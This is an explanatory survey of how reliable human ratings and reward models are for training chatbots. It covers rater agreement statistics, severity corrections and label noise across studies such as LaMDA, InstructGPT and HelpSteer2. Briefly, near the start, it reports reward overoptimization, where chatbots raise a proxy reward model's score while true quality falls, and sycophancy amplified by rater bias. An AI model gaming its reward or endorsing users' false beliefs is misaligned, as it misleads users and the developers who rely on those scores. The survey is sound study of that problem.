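Errors in a reward model matter more when developers use it to select replies. In *best-of-n sampling*, the chatbot writes several replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. That reply is probably good, but error has probably also raised its score.

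Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the reliability of the score is 0.68. With a perfect reward model, the best of 100 replies would be 2.51 standard deviations better than average. With a reliability of 0.68, the gain is

√0.68 × 2.51 = 2.07

A perfect reward model could achieve the same gain with about 32 replies.

The score also overstates the gain in quality. In the same units, the winning reply scores 3.04 above average, but the expected gain in quality is only 68% of that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the rule that the expected gain in quality equals the gain in score multiplied by the reliability. Multiplying every score by 0.68 would correct the overstatement, but the same reply would still win, so it wouldn't recover the lost quality.

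The 0.68 describes the trained reward model, not its labels. It happens to equal the reliability of five raters' average specificity judgment in the Meena data, but a reward model trained on such labels could be much more or less reliable than they are. Random label errors largely average out over a big training set. The remaining errors come from biases that raters share, too little data, and the limits of the model.

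Gao and colleagues showed that a reward model can have serious errors even when its labels have none. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and always labeled the reply it scored higher as better. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and trained chatbots to score well on those smaller models. The large model's scores for the chatbots rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

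Independent, normally distributed error can't explain that fall. It makes selection less effective, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) suggests that the errors in these experiments depended on quality. For example, if a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad replies but makes large errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre replies that it greatly overrates.

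Shared bias can also change the chatbot without lowering quality. If the error in the best-of-100 example came entirely from raters' shared preference for longer replies, and length were unrelated to quality, the winning reply would be 2.07 standard deviations better than average but also 1.42 standard deviations longer. If length made replies worse, the gain in quality would be smaller.

Shapira and colleagues analyze the same process for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. If raters' bias leads the reward model to score agreement above correction on average, mild optimization makes the chatbot agree more. The effect is close to zero if the original chatbot almost never endorses the false belief, because training has very little to amplify.

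### Modeling each rater separately

One response to all this is that the basic Bradley-Terry model is simply too crude, because it treats raters as interchangeable. Statisticians have models that don't. In one that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes, each rater *u* has a reliability γ_u:

P(rater *u* prefers A to B) = logistic(γ_u × (s_A − s_B))

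Here *s* is the quality of each reply. A rater with γ near zero chooses almost at random, so the model gives their labels little weight. An older method, from *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), estimates how often each rater flips a label. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for differences in how raters use a 0–100 scale. Perhaps, then, a good enough model of the raters could account for their disagreement.

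Developers can correct for random label flips if they know how often raters make them. If raters flip 20% of labels, developers can recover the true rate of 80% from the observed 68%, since (0.68 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.80. If one rater flips 5% of labels and another flips 35%, the first rater's vote should ideally count nearly five times as much.

Modeling each rater's reliability can worsen a bias that most raters share. The model estimates reliability from how well a rater's labels agree with everyone else's. If most raters favor long replies, the model will estimate that the few who ignore length are unreliable and give their labels less weight.

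Developers could instead estimate each rater's taste for length and subtract it, but the labels don't show what a neutral taste would be. If the model adds 0.4 to the quality of every longer reply and subtracts 0.4 from every rater's taste for length, its predictions don't change. It can learn that Ann likes long replies more than Ben does, but not whether their shared taste is a bias or a sound judgment. To settle that, developers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as checks by experts.

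A reward model needs separate quality scores for groups with different preferences. With only one score per reply, it may treat a consistent minority as unreliable. To estimate separate scores, developers need to know which labels came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices aren't enough. A 50–50 split could mean that all raters chose at random, that half firmly prefer one reply and half the other, or that everyone considers the replies equal but had to pick one.

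Asking the same raters twice helps separate these explanations. Disagreement is noise if raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, and lasting if they never contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between how often raters contradict one another and how often they contradict themselves measures lasting disagreement, provided that raters answer afresh each time. Raters who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Identifying ties requires letting raters decline to choose.

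Rankings can also help identify different types of rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough for this and that raters must rank at least three replies. InstructGPT's contractors produced such rankings, but the software split them into pairs.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether better information about raters could improve a reward model, and by how much. They simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average preference in 89.6% of test cases. Using labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%, but required labels from every type of rater on every pair.

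Even perfect records of who chose what wouldn't show whether A or B has the higher average utility in the example with two groups. The rater-specific formula multiplies reliability by the difference in quality, so a reliability of 1 and a preference of 20 units predict the same choices as a reliability of 4 and a preference of 5 units. Average utility favors B by 5 units if the minority cares four times as much as the majority, but it favors A by 1 unit if both groups care equally and the minority is four times as consistent.

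## Studies that score single replies or conversations

Google used pointwise ratings directly in training LaMDA, its 2022 chatbot. Thoppilan and colleagues asked people to chat with LaMDA about any topic and collected 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns. Other raters then judged LaMDA's replies, answering the questions about sensibleness and specificity used to evaluate Meena, plus a new one about *interestingness*. A reply counted as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful.

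Five raters judged each reply, answering yes, no or maybe. The reply got a positive label if at least three said yes. As with Meena, a reply counted as specific for a rater only if that rater had called it sensible, and as interesting only if it was both sensible and specific.

These rules favor negative labels. "Maybe" had the same effect as "no", and raters were instructed to choose the negative answer when in doubt. A reply also needs three yeses in a row to count as interesting, which makes that label harder to get. If a reply has all three qualities and each rater recognizes each quality 86% of the time, the reply will be labeled "sensible" 98% of the time. But only 64% of raters will say yes to all three questions, so it will be labeled "interesting" just 74% of the time. A reply that is sensible and specific but dull would be mislabeled "interesting" only about 1% of the time.

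The developers trained LaMDA to predict these labels for new replies. The training labels did not distinguish a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one. In conversation, LaMDA wrote several replies, discarded any that it predicted were unsafe, and chose the one with the best predicted quality. Sensibleness counted three times as much as either specificity or interestingness. The developers also used the predictions to cut 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue to 800,000, and trained LaMDA to write like the remaining turns. Any bias in the labels could therefore affect both the replies LaMDA wrote and its choice among them.

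Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine patterns of disagreement between raters and did little to check the labels against expert judgments. They described the 116 people who rated safety, a third of whom were aged 25 to 34, but not the people who rated quality. They acknowledged that their raters might not reflect LaMDA's users.

LaMDA's training worked by the developers' own measure. Raters judged 92.3% of the trained model's replies sensible, and they found its replies interesting more often than replies written by crowd workers. LaMDA could not have learned from the labels unless they contained a consistent signal. But the test used the same questions and three-out-of-five rule as the training labels, so a taste shared by both sets of raters would also have raised the scores.

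### Eighteen scores for one conversation

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters agree on 18 qualities of a conversation, including accuracy, trust, rapport and humanness. The researchers recruited 124 people to read 200 conversations in which one person recommends movies to another. The raters scored each quality from 1 to 5 while imagining themselves as the person looking for a movie.

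Each rater judged nine of the 200 conversations, plus a nonsensical one as a check. The team removed seven raters who failed this or other checks. The remaining 117 produced 1,053 sets of scores, about five for each conversation. The table gives the reliability of some of these scores, both for one rater and for the average of about five raters.

| Quality | One rater | About five raters |
|---|---|---|
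| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Differences between conversations accounted for only 30% of the variation in single scores, even for accuracy and satisfaction. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require ten raters for accuracy and thirty for humanness. Single labels in the Meena study were about as reliable for specificity (0.30) as single scores were for accuracy and satisfaction, and somewhat more reliable for sensibleness (0.42).

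Everyone in these conversations was human, so there may have been few real differences in humanness for raters to find, which could explain the low agreement. The same raters might agree much better about a mixture of good and bad chatbots. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they applied a questionnaire meant for chatbots to conversations between people.

Accuracy scores have a different weakness. A recommendation's accuracy depends on the taste of the person who asked for it, which a stranger can only guess from the transcript. Müller and colleagues compared their raters with one another and not with the original movie seekers, so the raters could have agreed on wrong scores.

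### The halo effect

Müller and colleagues averaged the scores for each conversation and found that 13 of the 18 qualities fell into three groups of closely correlated qualities. The first group contained satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to purchase. The second contained accuracy, understanding, usefulness, ease of use, transparency and the quality of the responses. The third covered how attentive and adaptable the recommender seemed, and how much control the user had.

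They attribute this to the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences judgments of specific qualities. A rater who likes a conversation may score it highly for accuracy and trust without considering either separately. The pace may have encouraged this. The median rater read ten conversations and gave 180 scores in about 23 minutes, or less than eight seconds per score, including reading time.

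The correlations alone don't prove a halo effect. Someone who understands what you want will probably recommend better movies, so scores for understanding and accuracy could rise together even if raters judged each independently.

The five remaining qualities, which included humanness and rapport, had weaker correlations with the rest. Random error also weakens correlations, so this doesn't show that raters judged these qualities separately. Even if the humanness and satisfaction scores measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.69 would limit their expected correlation to about 0.53 (the square root of 0.41 × 0.69), assuming their errors are independent.

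If the halo effect is real, asking raters about more qualities gives a reward model little extra to learn from. The effect could also explain why raters agreed most about accuracy and satisfaction, since they may only have agreed about whether they liked the conversation. A chatbot trained on such accuracy scores could raise them by being more pleasant.

### Does severity explain the zeros?

Müller and colleagues also calculated reliability with a second formula, which gave zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They think large differences in how strict the raters were hid the differences between conversations. But the two formulas should give nearly the same answer, however strict some raters are.

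The formula behind the table separates rater severity from the remaining error:

reliability = conversation variance ÷ (conversation variance + rater variance + remaining error)

The second formula is the *one-way ICC*, the same ratio with everything except the conversations in a single error term.

Suppose conversations contribute a variance of 30, severity 20 and the remaining error 50. The first formula gives 30 ÷ (30 + 20 + 50), or 0.30. The second gives 30 ÷ (30 + 70), which is also 0.30. Severity lowers both results equally because both denominators include it. Leaving it out would give 30 ÷ 80, or 0.38.

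Estimates from real data can differ a little, especially when raters share many conversations, but here each rater saw only nine of the 200. An estimation error is more likely, such as software that wrongly stopped at a conversation variance of zero. Müller and colleagues had calculated that their study had an 80% chance of detecting an ICC as low as 0.06, so true values between 0.12 and 0.30 should almost never produce 17 zeros.

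Two other results support this. Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts differences in rater severity as disagreement, was 0.28 for accuracy, close to the 0.30 in the table. For transparency, the only quality with a one-way ICC above zero, both formulas gave 0.22. The reliabilities in the table are therefore still usable, but the one-way ICCs of zero are not evidence that severity was a large part of the error.

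### Adjusting for strict raters

The simplest remedy for rater severity is to rescale each rater's scores. *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (Graham, Qureshi and colleagues, 2024) did this in a contest between seven chatbots. Crowd workers talked to each chatbot and scored it from 0 to 100 on qualities such as how interesting or fluent it was. The organizers then subtracted the rater's average from each score and divided the result by the rater's standard deviation. This works well when every rater judges every chatbot, because a rater's low average can't then come from having been given worse chatbots.

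The organizers also had every rater talk to a chatbot known to give bad responses, and kept only the raters who scored it significantly lower than the other chatbots. About 18% passed, while 94% of the raters in the movie study passed its checks. The two studies used different crowds and checks, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many crowd workers are careful.

Rescaling is less fair when raters judge different replies, because someone who happens to get bad replies will look strict. The *many-facet Rasch model* tries to separate the two. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain, it splits a score into contributions from the thing rated, the question and the rater:

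ln(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the quality of the reply, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*.

Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give a reply a 4 or a 5. A rater with a severity of 1 who is choosing between the same two scores gives the 5 only 27% of the time. The model uses many such differences to estimate how strict each rater is, but the raters' work has to overlap. If two groups judge separate sets of replies, the model can't distinguish strict raters from bad replies.

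*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applied a version of this model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and various language models. They rated factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Summaries aren't conversation, but OpenAI trained some of these models with the same general method it later used for InstructGPT.

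At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to many raters giving a lot of 7s. Kappa, like alpha, falls when most scores are the same. For factual accuracy, 68.5% of the paired scores matched exactly.

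In the Rasch analysis, three of the fifteen raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, even though all fifteen had been trained. One of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for differences between raters changed the ranking of the models. T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that unusually strict raters had lowered some models' scores.

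The new ranking is weak evidence for this because the researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to each source of summaries. A single model of all 19 sources could not be estimated from the data. The model's predictions depend only on the difference between a summary's quality and a rater's severity, so adding 1 to every quality and every severity changes none of them. Each fit therefore needs its own zero point, commonly set by making the average severity zero, and quality estimates from different fits are not directly comparable.

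Suppose two models are equally good, but every rater who judged the first has a severity of 1, while those who judged the second have a severity of 0. If the two sets of ratings were fitted separately, the first model's raters would count as average, so the adjustment would not remove their severity and the model's summaries would look 1 unit worse than they are. Before comparing a scale fitted to human ratings with one fitted to ratings by language models, Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the two scales on a shared question. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not describe such a step.

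There are other reasons to doubt that severity caused the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. Part of the change appeared even under a simpler statistical model that left out severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Three psychiatrists

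Experts might agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The replies answered invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the scales and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

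| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
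| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The experts' single-rater ICCs cover about the same range as those of the crowd workers who read conversations about movies. Experts may still be more reliable, because their task was different and arguably harder. The replies also came from capable chatbots, and if most of the replies were fairly similar in quality, that alone would make the ICCs low.

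The ICC was lowest for boundaries, which measured how well a reply acknowledged the chatbot's limitations, because Raters A and C applied different standards. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

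A constant gap between the psychiatrists' scores can produce a negative alpha, even if they didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. If A always gave a 4 and C always gave a 2, they would disagree on every reply, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ only about half the time, so alpha would be about −1.

Adjusting for severity wouldn't solve this. It could raise C's scores until their average matched A's, but 332 identical scores don't show which of those replies is better. Averaging the two psychiatrists' scores would give a typical reply a 3, which neither thought it deserved. More psychiatrists would make the average more precise, but it would still depend on how many of them shared C's rule.

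Jafari and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement is of this kind. Based on the interviews, they describe Rater A as mainly concerned with safety, Rater B with whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and Rater C with cultural context. Their argument is convincing for boundaries, where the scores closely match the rule that Rater C described, but less certain for the other seven qualities. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so some of the disagreement could be inconsistency that a second round would have revealed.

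The scores for harm are particularly hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but they take C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm to mean that C saw the most harm. If 5 was the safest score, C saw the least harm of the three. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly separated the two. As with the movie conversations, an overall impression may have determined both.

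The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies where mistakes would be most serious. Their scores for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

### Asking what a reply does

C's rule would make a good yes/no question: does the reply state that it comes from an AI and not a professional? A and C could probably agree on the answer, even if they still disagreed about how much this disclosure matters.

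In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) built an evaluation method, ABC-Eval, from questions about specific chatbot behaviors. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, and raters marked whether each chatbot reply showed any of 16 behaviors. These included contradicting itself, getting a fact wrong, ignoring what the user had just said, and reacting appropriately to someone's emotions.

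Raters first practiced on three conversations the researchers had written. After each one, they saw where their answers differed from the correct ones and why. To qualify for most tasks, they had to make mistakes on fewer than three replies in the last practice conversation.

Finch and colleagues expected these yes/no questions to give more reliable results than scales, and they refined the definitions through repeated pilots to improve agreement. They compared the method with 1-to-5 scores for whole conversations, 1-to-5 scores for single replies, and choices between two conversations. They judged the methods on agreement between raters, ability to tell chatbots apart, connection to overall quality, and whether each measure added something new. They concluded that yes/no questions were more suitable than the alternatives for measuring separate qualities. This conclusion combines all four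 criteria, so it doesn't show how much agreement improved. Training and screening raters would also tend to raise agreement with any type of question.

Specific questions about rare behaviors can also have a low alpha, because alpha falls when one answer dominates. If a chatbot insults the user in 2% of its replies and raters judge 97% of replies correctly, alpha will be only 0.37.

The method also takes much more work. A conversation in the study had about 15 chatbot replies, so checking each for 16 behaviors takes around 240 answers, compared with eight scores when raters judge the whole conversation. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) tested whether language models could detect these behaviors, but used only the nine that Finch and colleagues had found most informative about quality.

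The method doesn't capture the rater's overall judgment. If one reply is warm but gets a fact wrong, and another is correct but cold, the labels can describe both accurately without showing which is better. To train a chatbot on the labels, developers would have to decide how much each behavior counts. LaMDA's developers made a simple version of this decision when they gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of their other two labels. With 16 behaviors, the weights would strongly influence what the chatbot learned, and developers rather than raters would choose them.

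## Studies that compare pairs of replies

In a pairwise choice, the rater decides how much each quality counts. Suppose one reply deserves 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and another deserves 3 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. Ann gives accuracy 70% of the weight and warmth 30%, so she values the replies at 4.1 and 3.6 and chooses the more accurate one. Ben gives accuracy 40% and warmth 60%, so he values them at 3.2 and 4.2 and chooses the warmer one.

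Comparing pairs of replies removes differences in how harshly raters score, but not differences in what they care about. It also makes raters choose between replies they would otherwise score the same. The psychiatrist who gave 332 of 360 replies a 2 for boundaries would have had to choose between those replies, but the choice might have meant very little if neither reply contained the reminder the psychiatrist was looking for.

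### Agreement in data that trained assistants

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports early agreement figures for this kind of data. Raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model and then a summarizer, much as it later did for InstructGPT. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, though the margins of error overlap. The raters had learned the task by practicing on pairs that the researchers had already judged. OpenAI kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

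Agreement also depended on the pair, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of pairs, and on about 95% when they had discussed the pairs first.

For InstructGPT, the raters who labeled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Raters in a second group, who produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Anthropic didn't select its raters by agreement. When its researchers judged about 320 pairs from the test set, they agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points because the sample was so small. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did worse on it than on the full test set.

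These systems are long obsolete, but newer figures are no higher. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the individual labels in two later datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct choices between HelpSteer2's replies. Raters could not choose a tie, a rule partly inspired by Anthropic's work and Meta's Llama 2. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) each had new people judge pairs from Anthropic's data.

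| Data | Who agreed with whom | Pairs | Ties and disputed pairs | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with researchers | Summaries by one model | Excludes ties | 77% | 0.54 |
| Same | Researchers with each other | Summaries by one model | Excludes ties | 73% | 0.46 |
| Same | Raters with each other | Shared part of training set | Excludes ties | 72% | 0.44 |
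| InstructGPT | Training raters with each other | Unstated | Unstated | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Other raters with each other | Unstated | Unstated | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowd workers | About 320 | Excludes weakest preferences | 63% | 0.26 |
| HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues | Three to five raters per pair | 12,000 | Includes all | | 0.39 (weighted kappa) |
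| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | Four raters per pair | 10,000 | Includes all | | 0.27 (weighted kappa) |
| Wang and colleagues | Three to five raters per pair | About 10,000 | No ties allowed | | 0.49 (weighted kappa) |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two raters per pair | 720 | Includes ties | 59% | 0.40 (weighted kappa) |
| de Langis and colleagues | Three raters per pair | 1,000 | No tie option | | 0.25 (alpha) |
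| Same | New raters with Anthropic's original ones | 1,000 | No tie option | 59% | 0.18 |

Where the last column names no coefficient, it comes from the raw agreement. If the two replies appear in random order, people choosing blindly agree half of the time, so an agreement rate of *a* becomes

(*a* − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2*a* − 1

Two raters choosing at random between two replies would agree 50% of the time, so an agreement rate of 73% is 0.46 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. A slight preference for one position hardly changes this. If raters choose the second reply 53% of the time, chance agreement is 50.2%.

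The rows aren't strictly comparable. Some use weighted kappa, and excluding ties raises agreement because it removes many of the closest pairs.

Anthropic's original raters had written the requests themselves and the new raters had not, so the 59% in the last row doesn't necessarily mean that the original raters were careless.

### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

Agreement between raters limits how well a reward model can score on a test of its accuracy. Suppose every rater sides with the majority view with the same probability *p* on every pair. Two raters agree when both side with the majority or both side against it, so

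*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which gives *p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

An agreement rate of 73% implies that each rater sides with the majority about 84% of the time, and 63% implies about 76%. The 76% figure assumes that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers were equally likely to side with the majority. If the researchers did so 90% of the time, the crowd workers would have done so only 66% of the time.

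Developers usually test a reward model on pairs it hasn't seen, each labeled with a single rater's choice. A model that always picked the majority's favorite would still be marked wrong whenever that rater was in the minority. With *p* at 84%, its measured accuracy could not exceed 84%.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In an extreme case, raters all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two raters then agree 73% of the time, as before, but the best possible reward model also scores only 73%. The ceiling must lie between these two cases, at 73% to 84% for data like InstructGPT's and 63% to 76% for data like Anthropic's.

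The ceiling for OpenAI's summarization data is probably close to the top of the range, about 83%. When OpenAI replaced one rater's choice with the majority of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It should have risen to about 78% if all pairs were equally hard, and not at all if all the disagreement came from pairs where raters chose at random. The estimate is rough, and the test used only the pairs that enough people had judged.

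A reward model can match human agreement and still have room to improve. OpenAI's larger reward model agreed with raters about news summaries 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, but the highest agreement any model could have reached on that test was somewhere between 67% and 79%. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though most of its training labels came from crowd workers. This would be expected if much of the crowd workers' error was random and averaged out in training.

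A high ceiling isn't always good news, because a bias that raters share raises it too.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They counted a pair as having "diverging preferences" if raters preferred different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. Some raters strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other in 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2 and 11% of all pairs in MultiPref.

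Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed likely reasons for the disagreement. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
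| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

For example, one user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies are 356 and 53 words long. In another pair, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. Both replies are reasonable readings of the request. One describes how robust and scalable the database is, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input.

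Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. Taste probably does matter a lot, but this evidence can't show how much. The researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the replies without asking the raters, and it is easy to find a plausible reason for a disagreement that came from inattention. They also classified only pairs with diverging preferences. Replies often differ in length, so the 44% doesn't show that length differences are more common in disputed pairs than in pairs on which everyone agrees. The samples were also small, at most 100 pairs from each dataset.

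The study also tested whether reward models give two replies similar scores when raters disagree about which is better, as they should in theory. One reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters had agreed which was better. The average gap was still 1.34 points when raters had strong and opposite preferences, and it was 0.86 when most raters considered the replies equal.

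Combining the labels before training, as LaMDA's developers did, hides split votes. Training on every individual label brought the two replies' scores closer together in disputed pairs, but also in pairs on which raters agreed, so the gap between the scores was still a poor guide to which pairs were disputed.

### Eight reward models against the labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's labels against eight reward models that had performed well on RewardBench, a standard test. All eight models agreed with the human choice on 37.1% of pairs, four to seven agreed on 37.2%, one to three on 18.7%, and none on 7.1%. Yeh and colleagues conclude that over 25% of the data may be unreliable.

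This figure is about what would be expected given the low agreement between people. If each rater sides with the majority 76% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority opinion would differ from 24% of the labels. Many of those labels would be minority views rather than mistakes.

Reward models can also reproduce the preferences of whoever labeled their training data. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with one from Skywork, whose training data seem to have included pairs judged by GPT-4. On difficult test pairs where humans had judged which reply was better, the two models scored within about 2 points of each other. Where GPT-4 had made the judgments, Skywork's model scored 11 to 19 points higher. Agreement among eight reward models may therefore only reflect training data from similar sources.

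Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, as a check that didn't depend on the models. These new raters could say that both replies were good or both were bad, which Anthropic's raters could not. When all eight models had rejected the original choice, the new raters usually rejected it too. In one such pair, someone asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater chose a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

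Yeh and colleagues examined the cases where the new majority and all eight models rejected the original label, and judged 64% of them to be clear mistakes. All eight models rejected 7.1% of the labels, so the clear mistakes in this group make up at most about 4.5% of the data. This estimate is rough because it is based on 40 pairs or fewer.

When the three new raters disagreed with each other, clear mistakes explained only 2% of cases. In 37%, the raters noticed the same strengths and faults but disagreed about how much these mattered. In 29%, they valued different things, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question, and in 28%, the request was a matter of taste. Anthropic's data does contain obvious mistakes, but they seem to account for little of the disagreement between people.

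When both replies are bad, a forced choice may be close to random. In the half of the sample about harmlessness, the new raters often called both replies bad, usually because both gave harmful advice or were wrong or irrelevant. Choices between such replies add noise and can also teach a reward model to prefer some minor feature of a bad reply.

Yeh and colleagues also tried to clean the data by reversing the labels that all eight models had rejected and removing the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models had agreed with the label. A chatbot trained on the original data predicted 72% of the original test labels, while one trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% of the cleaned test labels. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the cleaning reversed or removed many of the labels that were hardest for models to predict.

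### How raters read

Disagreement might mean that some raters don't read carefully. To find out, de Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over it to read. This let the researchers record which words each rater looked at, for how long and in what order.

Raters who disagreed with each other spent slightly longer reading than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the two replies. If haste were the main cause of disagreement, the raters who disagreed should have read faster. It seems more likely that some pairs were hard to decide, so people took longer and still reached different conclusions. The differences are small, though, and people may read differently when they have to uncover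 the text with a mouse.

Raters reread part of the text in 54% of cases, most often the reply they eventually chose. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed. Many seem to have formed a preference and then checked it.

Raters tended to skip the ends of replies, especially of those they rejected. That saves time when a reply starts badly, but raters could easily miss a mistake in the last paragraph. Raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and those who disagreed 57%, a difference that could easily be chance, so skipping didn't show up as disagreement. If most raters skip the ends, they will miss the same mistakes, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn that the ends matter less.

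### Scores and choices on the same replies

Researchers often assume that people agree more when they choose between replies than when they score each one. Testing this requires collecting both kinds of judgment on the same replies.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores with direct choices for 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen people scored individual replies from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. The two methods gave different results for 59% of pairs. In about three-quarters of these conflicts, one method gave a tie and the other didn't. The methods favored opposite replies for only 14% of all pairs, and some of those conflicts must reflect ordinary disagreement between people, since different people did the scoring and the choosing.

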